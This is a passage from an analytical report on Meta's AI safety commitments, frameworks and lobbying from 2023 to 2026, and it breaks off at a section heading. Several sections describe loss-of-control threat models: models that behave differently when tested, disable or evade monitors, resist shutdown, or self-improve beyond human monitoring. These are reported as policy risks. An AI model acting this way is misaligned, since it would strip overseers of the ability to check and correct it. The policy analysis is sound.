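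Badanes proposed that responsibility should follow "meaningful control". This works well for a hosted service, because the company that can fix the system is responsible for it. With open weights, it could free the developer from responsibility, since Meta doesn't control what happens to a downloaded copy. The rule is fair only if it includes the control a developer had before publishing the weights. Sherman's test of who was best placed to prevent the harm could lead to the same result, but he didn't apply it to Meta.

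### The call for an AI bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its conclusions in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. It wanted the government to introduce an AI bill and set up a new regulator. It thought developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the dangers. It also described AI systems as opaque, using the phrase "black box".

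The Joint Committee on Human Rights made 20 recommendations, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reported that they included a duty of due diligence on everyone who designs, develops or uses AI, and possible approval before release for high-risk systems. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee also wanted some prohibition on developing very powerful systems such as superintelligence, but left the details to a public consultation. Depending on those details, Meta might have had to stop working on superintelligence, which Zuckerberg had made its main AI project.

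The committee therefore disagreed with Sherman about several things. He had praised Britain for relying on its existing regulators, while the committee wanted a new one. He had opposed licences in 2023, while the committee was willing to require advance approval, though for systems that threatened people's rights and not only for the most capable models. The committee did not set out to answer him. It had held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions, and many of its worries, such as facial recognition in public places and the profiling of prisoners, had little to do with his testimony. Not every witness wanted a new law. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, told the committee that the challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

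For a company like Meta, the duty of due diligence may matter more than the new regulator. When Stowell asked in 2023 about recall, Sherman assigned much of the work to the companies that build products with Meta's models. A duty on developers would apply to Meta before it published the weights, when it could still decide not to publish them.

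## Voluntary promises and opposition to binding rules, 2024–2025

In May 2024, six months after Sherman first testified to the House of Lords, Meta promised to decide in advance what level of danger would stop it from releasing a model. Its written reply to the British government had included no such limit. Over the next 14 months, Meta published its limits and opposed a California bill and a European code of practice that dealt with many of the same dangers.

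### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Meta among them, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The list includes only organisations, so it doesn't show who agreed on Meta's behalf. Clegg was still running Meta's global affairs at the time.

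Each company undertook to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit the following February. In it, the company would:

- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how it chose them and give examples
- describe how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- say what it would do if a model reached one
- assign responsibility inside the company, and explain what part governments, academics and others played in checking its work

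Companies that signed the Seoul text committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The White House commitments of July 2023 had called for tests but had not specified what a company should do after a bad result. The Seoul text also covered models that matched the best in the world, not only those that exceeded them, so Meta could no longer leave a model out because a rival's was slightly stronger.

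The Seoul promises moved in a different direction from Bletchley, although the British government said they built on it, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). Governments at Bletchley had talked about testing the next models themselves, but at Seoul each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, taking outside evaluations into account "as appropriate". The text says it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold, but no one could penalise a company that had.

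### The letter against California's SB 1047, June 2024

The following month Sherman wrote to Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, to object to his AI safety bill, SB 1047. According to GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle report, the bill covered only future models that cost at least $100 million to train and were larger than any then in existence. Developers would have had to test them for foreseeable harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or knock out the power grid. If a model caused mass havoc, the state attorney general, but not private citizens, could have sued its developer.

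Sherman's letter also went to Governor Gavin Newsom's staff and to key lawmakers. According to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a newsletter on Californian politics, Meta had not spoken out on AI regulation at state level before. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes from the letter, which ran to five pages. Sherman wrote that Meta shared Wiener's goal of "the safe and responsible development of the most capable AI models" and that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" the technology. He made four main objections:

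- The bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because there were no benchmarks for the safety tests it required.
- It made developers answer for what other people did with their models, including in situations they could not prevent.
- This liability would discourage companies from keeping their technology open.
- Small businesses and startups would then lose one of their main ways to compete.

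In these objections, Sherman disputed who should pay if a future model helped someone attack a power grid, and whether anyone could test for that risk beforehand. He did not deny that a model could help with such an attack.

#### The missing standards

Sherman's strongest point is about benchmarks. In June 2024 there was no agreed way to measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon, and a court would have had to decide whether a developer's tests were good enough. A company can reasonably promise to do its best with immature tests and still not want the attorney general to sue it over them.

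But Meta had just promised at Seoul to set thresholds and assess its models against them. Wiener said his bill only required large laboratories to do "the safety testing that they have publicly committed to doing". Sherman concluded only that the tests were too crude to support a law, which favoured Meta. If that was true, they were also a poor basis for deciding to publish a model's weights, which a company can't take back.

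The bill was also closer to what Sherman had told the Lords he wanted than his letter's tone suggests. In 2023 he had opposed licences and supported a legal duty on developers to assess their own models before release, with a regulator checking afterwards. Wiener's bill required no licence and would have had developers do the testing themselves. The main difference was liability. Sherman had wanted users to answer for irresponsible use, but SB 1047 could have made a developer pay for a catastrophe that a user caused.

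#### Who should answer for a modified model

Both sides of this argument compared AI with cars. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, said that a carmaker is liable when its seat belts fail. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that also opposed the bill, said it amounted to holding carmakers liable for accidents caused by drivers who had modified their cars.

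Midha's comparison is closer to what happens with an open-weight model, since a user who strips out its refusals has modified it. But the developer knows before release that some people will do this and can do so easily. A carmaker would have a weaker defence if any buyer could remove the car's speed limiter in an afternoon than if a customer had rebuilt the engine. Wiener had already amended the bill to clarify when changes to a model would release its original developer from liability, so both sides accepted that some changes should, and they were partly arguing about which ones.

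In response to the argument about small businesses, Wiener said that the bill "doesn't cover startups" and "doesn't ban open sourcing". Even if both statements were true, startups could have lost out if Meta had responded to the liability by keeping its models closed. Some small firms also feared that the bill would eventually cover them. Carlos Gaitan, whose San Diego company forecasts the weather with AI, worried that he could become liable if an arsonist used one of his forecasts. The bill didn't cover his models, and an arson attack is not the kind of disaster Wiener had in mind.

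Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also said the bill would drive companies out of California. Wiener called this a straw man, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. He said companies had made similar threats over his data privacy laws and had not followed through.

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters. Those protections would have mattered under the system Sherman had described to the Lords, because when developers assess their own models, a regulator may depend on staff to learn that an assessment was careless or dishonest.

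Newsom vetoed the bill. Wiener's office said his later bill, SB 53, would write into law the voluntary commitments that developers "like Meta, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic" had already made.

### Meta's Frontier AI Framework, February 2025

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, dated 3 February 2025, came out a week before the Seoul deadline. It set out the catastrophes Meta was trying to prevent and what the company would do if a model made one of them possible (Meta, 2025). It was the fullest account of severe risk Meta had yet published.

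Meta first listed catastrophic outcomes, then worked out "threat scenarios" (ways someone might use a model to cause one), and then identified the abilities a model would need to be useful in each scenario. Testers look for those abilities during training. If a model has them, Meta investigates whether the model could carry out the scenario.

| Outcome | Threat scenario |
|---|---|
| Automated break-in at a well-protected company | A model does the whole job, from entering the network to stealing secrets or demanding a ransom, for much less money or in much less time than criminals need now |
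| Automated discovery of serious software flaws | A model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take expert teams a month or more to find |
| Widespread fraud | A model runs long scams from first contact with the victim to moving the money |
| Spread of known, medium-impact chemical or biological weapons | Small groups with low or moderate skill manage complex laboratory work |
| Spread of high-impact biological weapons | A skilled and well-funded group produces a dangerous agent or makes a lesser one as harmful |
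| New kinds of biological weapon | A group with extensive resources develops a novel agent much faster |

Meta put a risk on the list only if the company could describe a plausible route to the outcome, the harm would be devastating and large in scale, existing tools were not enough to cause it, and its effects would be immediate or impossible to repair.

In July 2023 Clegg treated the idea of Llama 2 building a bioweapon as absurd. By February 2025 Meta had a detailed account of how a later model might help people make one, though it stressed that these outcomes did not reflect what its models could do at the time.

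Meta left loss of control off the list. It said it was better to concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons than to spread its efforts across "theoretical risks" that its technology might not plausibly present. It said it did take into account that a model might behave deceptively during tests, and that automated AI research might make a model more capable after release. But it set no threshold for a model that escaped human control, although it had promised at the White House to test whether its models could copy themselves. This omission probably explains why Sherman did not mention loss of control when he described Meta's tests to the Joint Committee on Human Rights a year later.

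#### The three risk levels

| Level | When it applies | What Meta says it will do | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario, and Meta can't reduce that risk in the planned use | Stop development | A few experts |
| High | The model gives significant help towards a scenario but doesn't make it possible | Not release the model, and reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team |
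| Moderate | The model gives no significant help | Release it, with safeguards that depend on the test results | Depends on the release plan |

Meta uses "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario would not happen without that particular model. A regulator or critic would find it hard to prove that a model meets this test. If two companies have equally dangerous models, neither model meets it.

The "high" level has a similar problem. Meta measures how much a model helps people by comparing its users with people who have only existing resources, including textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". This is sensible for a single release, because a model adds little danger if everyone already has one as good. Over several releases it could go wrong. Suppose five models in a row each help a would-be poisoner slightly more than the last. None of them counts as a significant step, yet the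 fifth might be far more useful to him than having no AI at all, and it would pass partly because it was compared with Meta's own earlier releases.

Meta's Framework also lets the company downgrade a model that reaches the critical level. When a model seems able to carry out a scenario, Meta pauses development and checks whether any other barrier to the catastrophe remains. If it finds one, it adds new scenarios to the Framework and reassesses the model, which can then drop to "high". The reasoning is that each scenario covers only one essential step toward a disaster, so a model that can do that step may still be unable to cause the disaster. That's true, but it means Meta can move a threshold after a model crosses it, when stopping would cost the company most.

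Meta gave no numbers. It wrote in a footnote that testing methods were not yet good enough to give a definitive figure for how much a model helps, so senior staff make the final judgement after consulting experts. Sherman had made the same complaint about SB 1047. Meta was honest about the problem, but its approach falls short of the Seoul text because outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold that depends only on the company's own judgement.

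Meta's Framework defined frontier AI in two ways. The introduction covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, the definition Meta had agreed to at Seoul, but the glossary included only models that exceed them.

The Framework still improved on Meta's October 2023 reply to the British government, because it named two results that would make Meta hold a model back. Meta also wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models", and that it would test each version with the tools an attacker might add to it. If Meta applied that testing commitment strictly, it could not count a model's trained refusals as a safeguard when planning to publish the weights.

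#### The December 2025 scores

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published after the Seoul summit. They based their 65 weighted criteria on standards from industries with long experience of managing danger, such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each of the 780 scores with a quotation and a reason.

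The companies' scores, including Meta's, ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Meta's Framework clearly has several of the common failings. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, partly because the companies used words such as "severe" without defining them. Many kept discretion over important decisions, such as whether to pause. Only Anthropic, G42, Cohere and Microsoft earned any points for having an executive responsible for managing risk, so Meta scored zero on that measure.

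Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that low scores might be natural in such a young field. They scored what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do, and looked more at whether a commitment existed than at how good it was. The scores are therefore a better guide to how far an outsider could hold Meta to its commitments than to how dangerous its models were.

That question had become a legal one by then. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own. Stelling and colleagues thought it unclear what would count as a violation. Vague wording therefore protects a company both when it decides on a release and if the state challenges that decision.

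#### The second version

Meta later replaced and renamed the document. According to *Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework Is a Sign*, a post on the small website CalcSnippets, Meta announced the replacement on 8 April 2026, alongside a safety report on its Muse Spark model.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control to the risks it covers, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have serious real-world effects, and have no feasible way to regain control. The company looks for two warning signs. The first is that it can no longer judge a model's safety before deployment, because testing has not kept up with development or because the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The second is that it can no longer monitor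 a model in use, because the model disables the monitors or learns to evade them.

Meta wrote that, despite many uncertainties, it assumed catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" from a system that had stopped performing as intended. In 2023 Clegg had said that AI with its own autonomy and agency did not exist.

Meta lowered the bar for its risk levels in many places, from a model that would "uniquely enable" a scenario to one that could "substantially contribute" to it. The new standard is much easier to meet and depends less on what competitors have released. At the same time, Meta softened the instructions for those levels, changing "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

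The softer labels change less than they seem to, because the first version already let Meta resume work once it had reduced the risk to moderate. But a flat instruction to stop is easier to enforce than a condition. Meta now says it will continue developing a critical model only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which uses one of the vague words that Stelling and colleagues had criticised.

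Other changes address criticisms directly. Meta will usually test models before adding safety measures, publish a report with each major release, and assess the risk from models it uses only internally. It also created the post of Director of Alignment and Risk, but the director reports to the chief AI officer, and either of them can approve a release. The chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, runs the laboratory that builds the models, so the new post isn't the independent check that the researchers found missing.

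### Kaplan in Brussels, February 2025

On 4 February 2025, the day after the date on the first Framework, Kaplan spoke about the EU's draft Code of Practice for general-purpose AI at an event Meta hosted in Brussels. He called the draft "unworkable and infeasible" and said it would add "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models" (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*). Kroet quoted him as saying Meta would not sign the draft as it stood, because it went beyond the law it was meant to explain. He also said that if Europe and the United States didn't work together, "the only winner will be China".

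The AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI, has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which are classed as posing "systemic risk", must also test them for misuse, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

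The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that follow the safety and security chapter agree to set up a framework for finding and reducing severe risks and to give it to the Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models.

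This broadly matched what Meta had promised at Seoul and had just published, except that the AI Office would see the document, the document had to meet criteria Meta hadn't written, and the range of risks was wider. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks the Commission expects the most advanced providers to address, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Meta's Framework of February 2025 covered only some of these.

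By referring to "Western" models, Kaplan implied that Chinese competitors would not face the same hurdles. The AI Act does not exempt them, and the Commission later sent information requests to Chinese companies too. His point would hold if the EU could enforce the rules only against companies with European offices and customers to lose. That is a reasonable worry about enforcement, but not a reason to think the safety measures are unnecessary.

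### Meta declines to sign, July 2025

Kaplan announced on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the final version of the EU's AI Code of Practice. He said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also pointed to the "Stop the Clock" petition, which 40 large businesses had signed, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*.

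| Kaplan's objection | When | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The Code goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" | July, and similar in February | Law |
| It creates "legal uncertainties for model developers" | July | Law |
| It puts hurdles in the way of Western open models | February | Cost and competition |
| It will "throttle" frontier AI in Europe and stunt companies that build on it | July | Competition |
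| Only China gains if Europe and the United States are divided | February | Competition between countries |

Other companies shared his legal objection. Eight digital industry groups had complained to the Commission in January that the draft added requirements the Act did not contain. The law allows a company to refuse the Code and comply with the Act alone, which could be a sensible choice if the groups were right.

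The Commission answered that the Code made compliance simpler. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it had been "Co-designed by AI stakeholders" and was "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Companies that signed would have less paperwork and more legal certainty, while others would have to prove compliance another way and could expect more inspections.

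That reply is fair about uncertainty, though it makes the Code look less voluntary. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Most of Meta's competitors signed the Code. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reported that OpenAI regarded it as a workable way to meet the rules and expand in Europe. Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. Mistral is the most awkward example for Kaplan, because it also publishes open-weight models. It had asked the EU to delay the Act for two years, and it signed even though the Commission declined.

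Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter of the Code, saying that it supported AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It criticized the rest of the Code for "overreach", TechInformed reported. Meta could have done the same if it had objected only to the chapters on copyright and transparency. Kaplan did not say in his published statement which measures went too far, so Meta might have refused because it objected to the safety rules, or because it decided that signing part of the Code wasn't worth the trouble.

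### Did Kaplan dispute the risk?

Kaplan did not discuss catastrophic risk in any of these reported remarks. Meta's summary of the Brussels interview, *Joel Kaplan on EU Regulation and Innovation*, mentions innovation, competitiveness and open source. Later that month he spoke at a conference of political and military leaders in Germany about the economic value of open models and the importance of Western nations winning the global AI race, according to Meta's *Joel Kaplan at the Munich Security Conference*.

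The AI summit in Paris fell between the two events. LeCun attended it, though he was a scientist and held no policy post.

Kaplan's argument needed a view on risk, because whether a safety rule is too burdensome depends on what it prevents. The summaries and press reports record him describing only the burden, though he may have said more, and a panel on European competitiveness is not an obvious place to discuss pathogens. Officials might accept slower development in Europe if they took the six catastrophes on Meta's own list seriously, but not if they thought a catastrophe almost impossible.

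Clegg said in 2023 that the dangerous models didn't exist and that there was time to prepare. Officials could dispute both claims, and anyone could check them against later events. Kaplan's statements about hurdles and throttling contain no claim about what AI can do, so the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 could not prove them wrong.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Meta's refusal didn't exempt it from the AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. For Meta, 3% would be billions of dollars.

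Publishing the weights doesn't exempt Meta either. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission's guidance exempts some open models from part of the documentation duty, but not those with systemic risk. Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have a transitional period, so Meta has more time to comply for its older Llama models than for anything it has launched in Europe since.

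The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, and the office can test the model itself if a reply is inadequate.

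By October the Commission was reviewing the replies. It has not named the companies, and a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. Virkkunen confirmed only that the safety questions had gone to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. If Meta was one of them, it could not rely on the Code in its reply and would have to show through its own documents and test results that it had met the Act's requirements.

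## Meta's message to governments in 2026

In the summer of 2025 Zuckerberg wrote in a public letter that Meta's AI systems were beginning to improve themselves, and that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable" (reprinted in SVDaily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta*, 2025). He expected superintelligence to "raise novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta stopped publishing the weights of new models after it reorganised its AI work that year, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr.

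In February 2026 Sherman was still assuring a parliamentary committee that there was time to build safeguards. In July Meta began an AI advertising campaign with the line "Call us optimists, call us dreamers" (Axios, *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign*, 2026). Zuckerberg followed it with a long letter in which he also said what the American government should do.

### Zuckerberg's letter of August 2026

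Zuckerberg published Meta's letter *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August. Most of it describes "personal superintelligence", his plan to give everyone a highly capable AI agent that pursues its owner's goals. Its passages on policy came while Washington was still deciding how to handle new models. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary review of advanced models before release, but his administration missed its 1 August deadline for announcing the details, according to AFP's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). Reporter.gr gives the planned review period as 30 days, which Zuckerberg thought was rather long for such a fast-moving technology.

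In the letter, Zuckerberg wrote that AI might gain enough power that it "puts humanity in peril", and he listed keeping control of superintelligence among the concerns Meta was working on. He also complained that the discussion among AI developers was "so filled with doom".

#### Delaying American releases

Zuckerberg wrote that any policy that slowed American releases, "even by a month", could endanger American leadership. He reasoned that competitors copy innovations within months and people always want the most advanced model, so even a two-month lead is very valuable.

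That describes a market well, but it is less convincing as an argument about national security, because the government could still use the model during a month's delay in its public release. Under Zuckerberg's other proposals, agencies would have the model before the public did.

Zuckerberg also wanted American policy to protect distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of someone else's model. He argued on principle that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. In July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for an end to industrial-scale distillation and for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*. Zuckerberg would still need to explain how protecting distillation fits with his wish for a longer American lead, since distillation is one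 way competitors catch up.

He was open to some delay, writing that if American companies were more than a few months ahead, "taking more time to mitigate new risks may lead to safer solutions". He objected to a fixed timetable and preferred "close proactive collaboration" between companies and the government. He didn't say who would decide whether the lead was long enough to wait.

#### Giving agencies interim versions

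Zuckerberg proposed that companies give the government "intermediate training checkpoints" of their new models, which are copies of a model's parameters saved partway through training. Companies would also lend technical staff to work with the government, using the unfinished model to find and repair security flaws in critical systems before the finished one was released.

This is a good idea for cyber defence. If a model is about to make software flaws much easier to find, the proposal gives defenders a useful head start without delaying the release. It also went further than anything Meta had offered the British government in October 2023, when the company listed only public documents under information sharing.

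It works less well as a safety check. A model can gain abilities late in training, and developers often add tools afterwards, so a test of a checkpoint may miss what the released version can do. Zuckerberg also gave the government no power to stop a release if its testers found something alarming. That matters most for open-weight models, which Meta said it would start publishing again. It released one, Glimmer, on the day of the letter.

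#### Biological weapons

On biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg wanted governments to focus on "limiting the physical production and distribution of harmful materials". He expected physical components to be easier to control than knowledge. He also asked for faster development and approval of treatments, and said companies should keep working to reduce these risks in their models.

Physical controls have an advantage over rules for AI companies because they also work against someone who uses a foreign model, a stolen model or a textbook. It would be a mistake for a government to neglect them, whatever Meta did.

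Zuckerberg's case for relying on them is weaker. He noted that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is little money in it. He admitted there were few precedents. But the work took scarce skill during those decades, and Meta's own Frontier AI Framework had listed the danger that a model might let people with low or moderate skill do it.

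He also wrote that Meta and others should adjust their strategy if "harmful examples emerge". A company can learn from early cases of fraud or ordinary hacking, but the first case involving a pathogen could be a catastrophe.

He wrote that companies should work with law enforcement to identify people who misuse their systems, but this promise has a similar gap. In the same letter he promised a private mode in which even Meta could not see what someone was doing with an agent. Meta also can't see how people use downloaded weights. So it could help identify only customers who used its servers with the private mode off.

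### Rejecting a coordinated slowdown

On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed him within hours. Zuckerberg declined three days later in a post on X. Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, reported that he believed every company had the incentive and the ability to move at the pace that safety required. As an example, Zuckerberg said Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it more secure, without first asking its rivals to do the same.

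It is a fair example, since Meta voluntarily gave up months of sales in a competitive market. It is also an easy case, because a leaky agent would have embarrassed Meta and driven customers away, giving the company a commercial reason as well as a safety one.

They can conflict on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable. In August Zuckerberg had called this a "dilemma": a company that didn't let its AI direct substantial computing power towards improving itself would "inherently fall behind". If he was right, a company that holds back alone falls behind one that doesn't, which is the usual reason for wanting an agreement.

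According to Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), Zuckerberg's alternative was for companies to commit the "significant majority" of their computing power to serving people, which he called one of the best ways to develop AI safely. He said Meta already did this.

Zuckerberg's other reason was liability, which he said gave companies a strong incentive to prevent harm. In 2024 Sherman had opposed SB 1047 partly because it would have made developers liable for what other people did with their models. Liability works for harms that a court can trace to a company and put a price on. Weeks before the post, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, though it admitted no wrongdoing. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, so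 the threat of a lawsuit gives companies too little reason to prevent one.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, shared Zuckerberg's scepticism. He said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. Amodei had asked for permission to coordinate, and an agreement among the leading companies to slow down could also protect them from competitors.

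### The White House accord, September 2026

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026).

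Meta had already offered much of this. In his August letter, Zuckerberg had said that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. In September, he had said that Meta Superintelligence Labs used independent evaluators in several areas.

The White House commitments of July 2023 named specific dangers to test for, including a model's ability to copy itself. The reported terms of the 2026 accord concern who checks a company's work. That is a useful addition for Meta because its own April framework let the chief AI officer, or a director who reported to him, approve a release, though a board committee could overrule either of them.

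How much it would do so depends on the directors. Zuckerberg acknowledged in the letter that Meta is "a founder-controlled company", and directors who disagree with a controlling founder can lose their seats. An outside auditor needs a standard to audit against. Sherman told California lawmakers in 2024 that no such standards existed for catastrophic risk, and an auditor who uses Meta's own criteria can establish only whether Meta followed them.

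### Kaplan's successors

*Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief* (Allen, 2026) reported on 20 October that Kaplan will leave in 2027 after a handover. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president and vice chairman, will take on external affairs. She also jointly runs Meta Compute, the programme that builds the company's AI infrastructure. C.J. Mahoney, the chief legal officer and a former trade official under Trump, will gain policy responsibilities. Brian Rice, who once worked for John Kerry, leads relations with the US government.

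Allen's account of Kaplan's record covers free expression, the defence of personalised advertising and good relations with the Trump administration. Powell McCormick's other job gives her a direct stake in how quickly Meta can build data centres, which Zuckerberg presented in his letter as a matter of national security.

### "Superintelligence is arriving"

On 22 November, Alexandr Wang published an essay on X that was much more alarmed in tone than anything Meta's policy staff had told a government. He was responding to news that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Meta's competitor Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked out the proof with Anthropic's model Claude.

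Wang began with a surprise from December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model started solving the hardest problems in a competition for American high-school students. He argued that these problems take more raw intellect than most engineers or business people ever need at work. Models still lacked specialist knowledge and practical know-how, but over the next two years they gained enough of both to become good at coding, cyberattacks and independent work.

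He thought the Riemann proof was the same kind of moment at a much higher level. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes the essay at length. Wang wrote that AI research is "much less intellectually demanding" than the Riemann Hypothesis, so models will be able to automate all of it and become "clearly superhuman at improving themselves". They would also speed up research on biology and weapons beyond what people could "understand or monitor".

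Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. He called it "lazy thinking" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that developers need only make it safe. He wrote that society should refuse a "handover" to AI, and that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

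#### Does the argument hold?

The proof had passed several computer checks, and the Free Press Journal, citing Scientific American, reported that independent mathematicians thought it almost certainly valid. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, still described it as unverified.

The larger doubt is whether progress in mathematics will carry over to AI research. A computer can check each line of a formal proof, and a mathematician needs no laboratory, while an AI researcher has to choose which questions are worth asking and then wait for expensive experiments. Wang listed "experimentation" among the remaining gaps, but seemed to think AI would close it as it had closed the gaps in coding.

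The evidence from 2026 partly supports him. AI was quickly taking over parts of AI research and development but was not yet doing all of it well. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

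The essay is also vague about control. No scale exists for measuring whether a machine is a thousand times smarter than a person, and something "hard to imagine" can still be possible. The International AI Safety Report 2026 identified evading monitoring, planning over long periods and resisting shutdown as abilities that could lead to loss of control. It judged that current systems did not have them to a dangerous degree, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. Wang was writing about later systems, so the two can both be right, and the disagreement is over how soon those systems will come.

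#### The follow-up on Muse

The next day Wang posted a clarification, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduced in full. He said the leaders of other laboratories had made many of the same points, and that his own point was that the path was "not inevitable". He said he was proud of what "Mark and I" had done to put safety first, including delaying Muse and leading on the "SI Accords that all of our peers have signed", presumably the White House accord. He also said Zuckerberg had called on all companies, including Meta, to use the "vast majority" of their computing power to serve people rather than for recursive self-improvement.

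Keeping most computing power for customers is the only change in Meta's behavior that the two posts describe, and it doesn't fully address the danger described in the essay. In August, Zuckerberg pointed out that a self-improving system might learn to get a hundred times more intelligence out of the same hardware. A company could then give 80% of its computing power to customers and still have most of its intelligence in the other 20%. He also said that Meta must allocate enough to self-improvement "to remain competitive". The measure would therefore slow the process Wang feared, perhaps by a lot, but would put no upper limit on it.

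The posts are also in tension with Zuckerberg's letter. Wang called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable, but Zuckerberg had written that people would be using it "in the next few years" and that the defining questions were who would have it and what they would do with it.

#### Who was speaking

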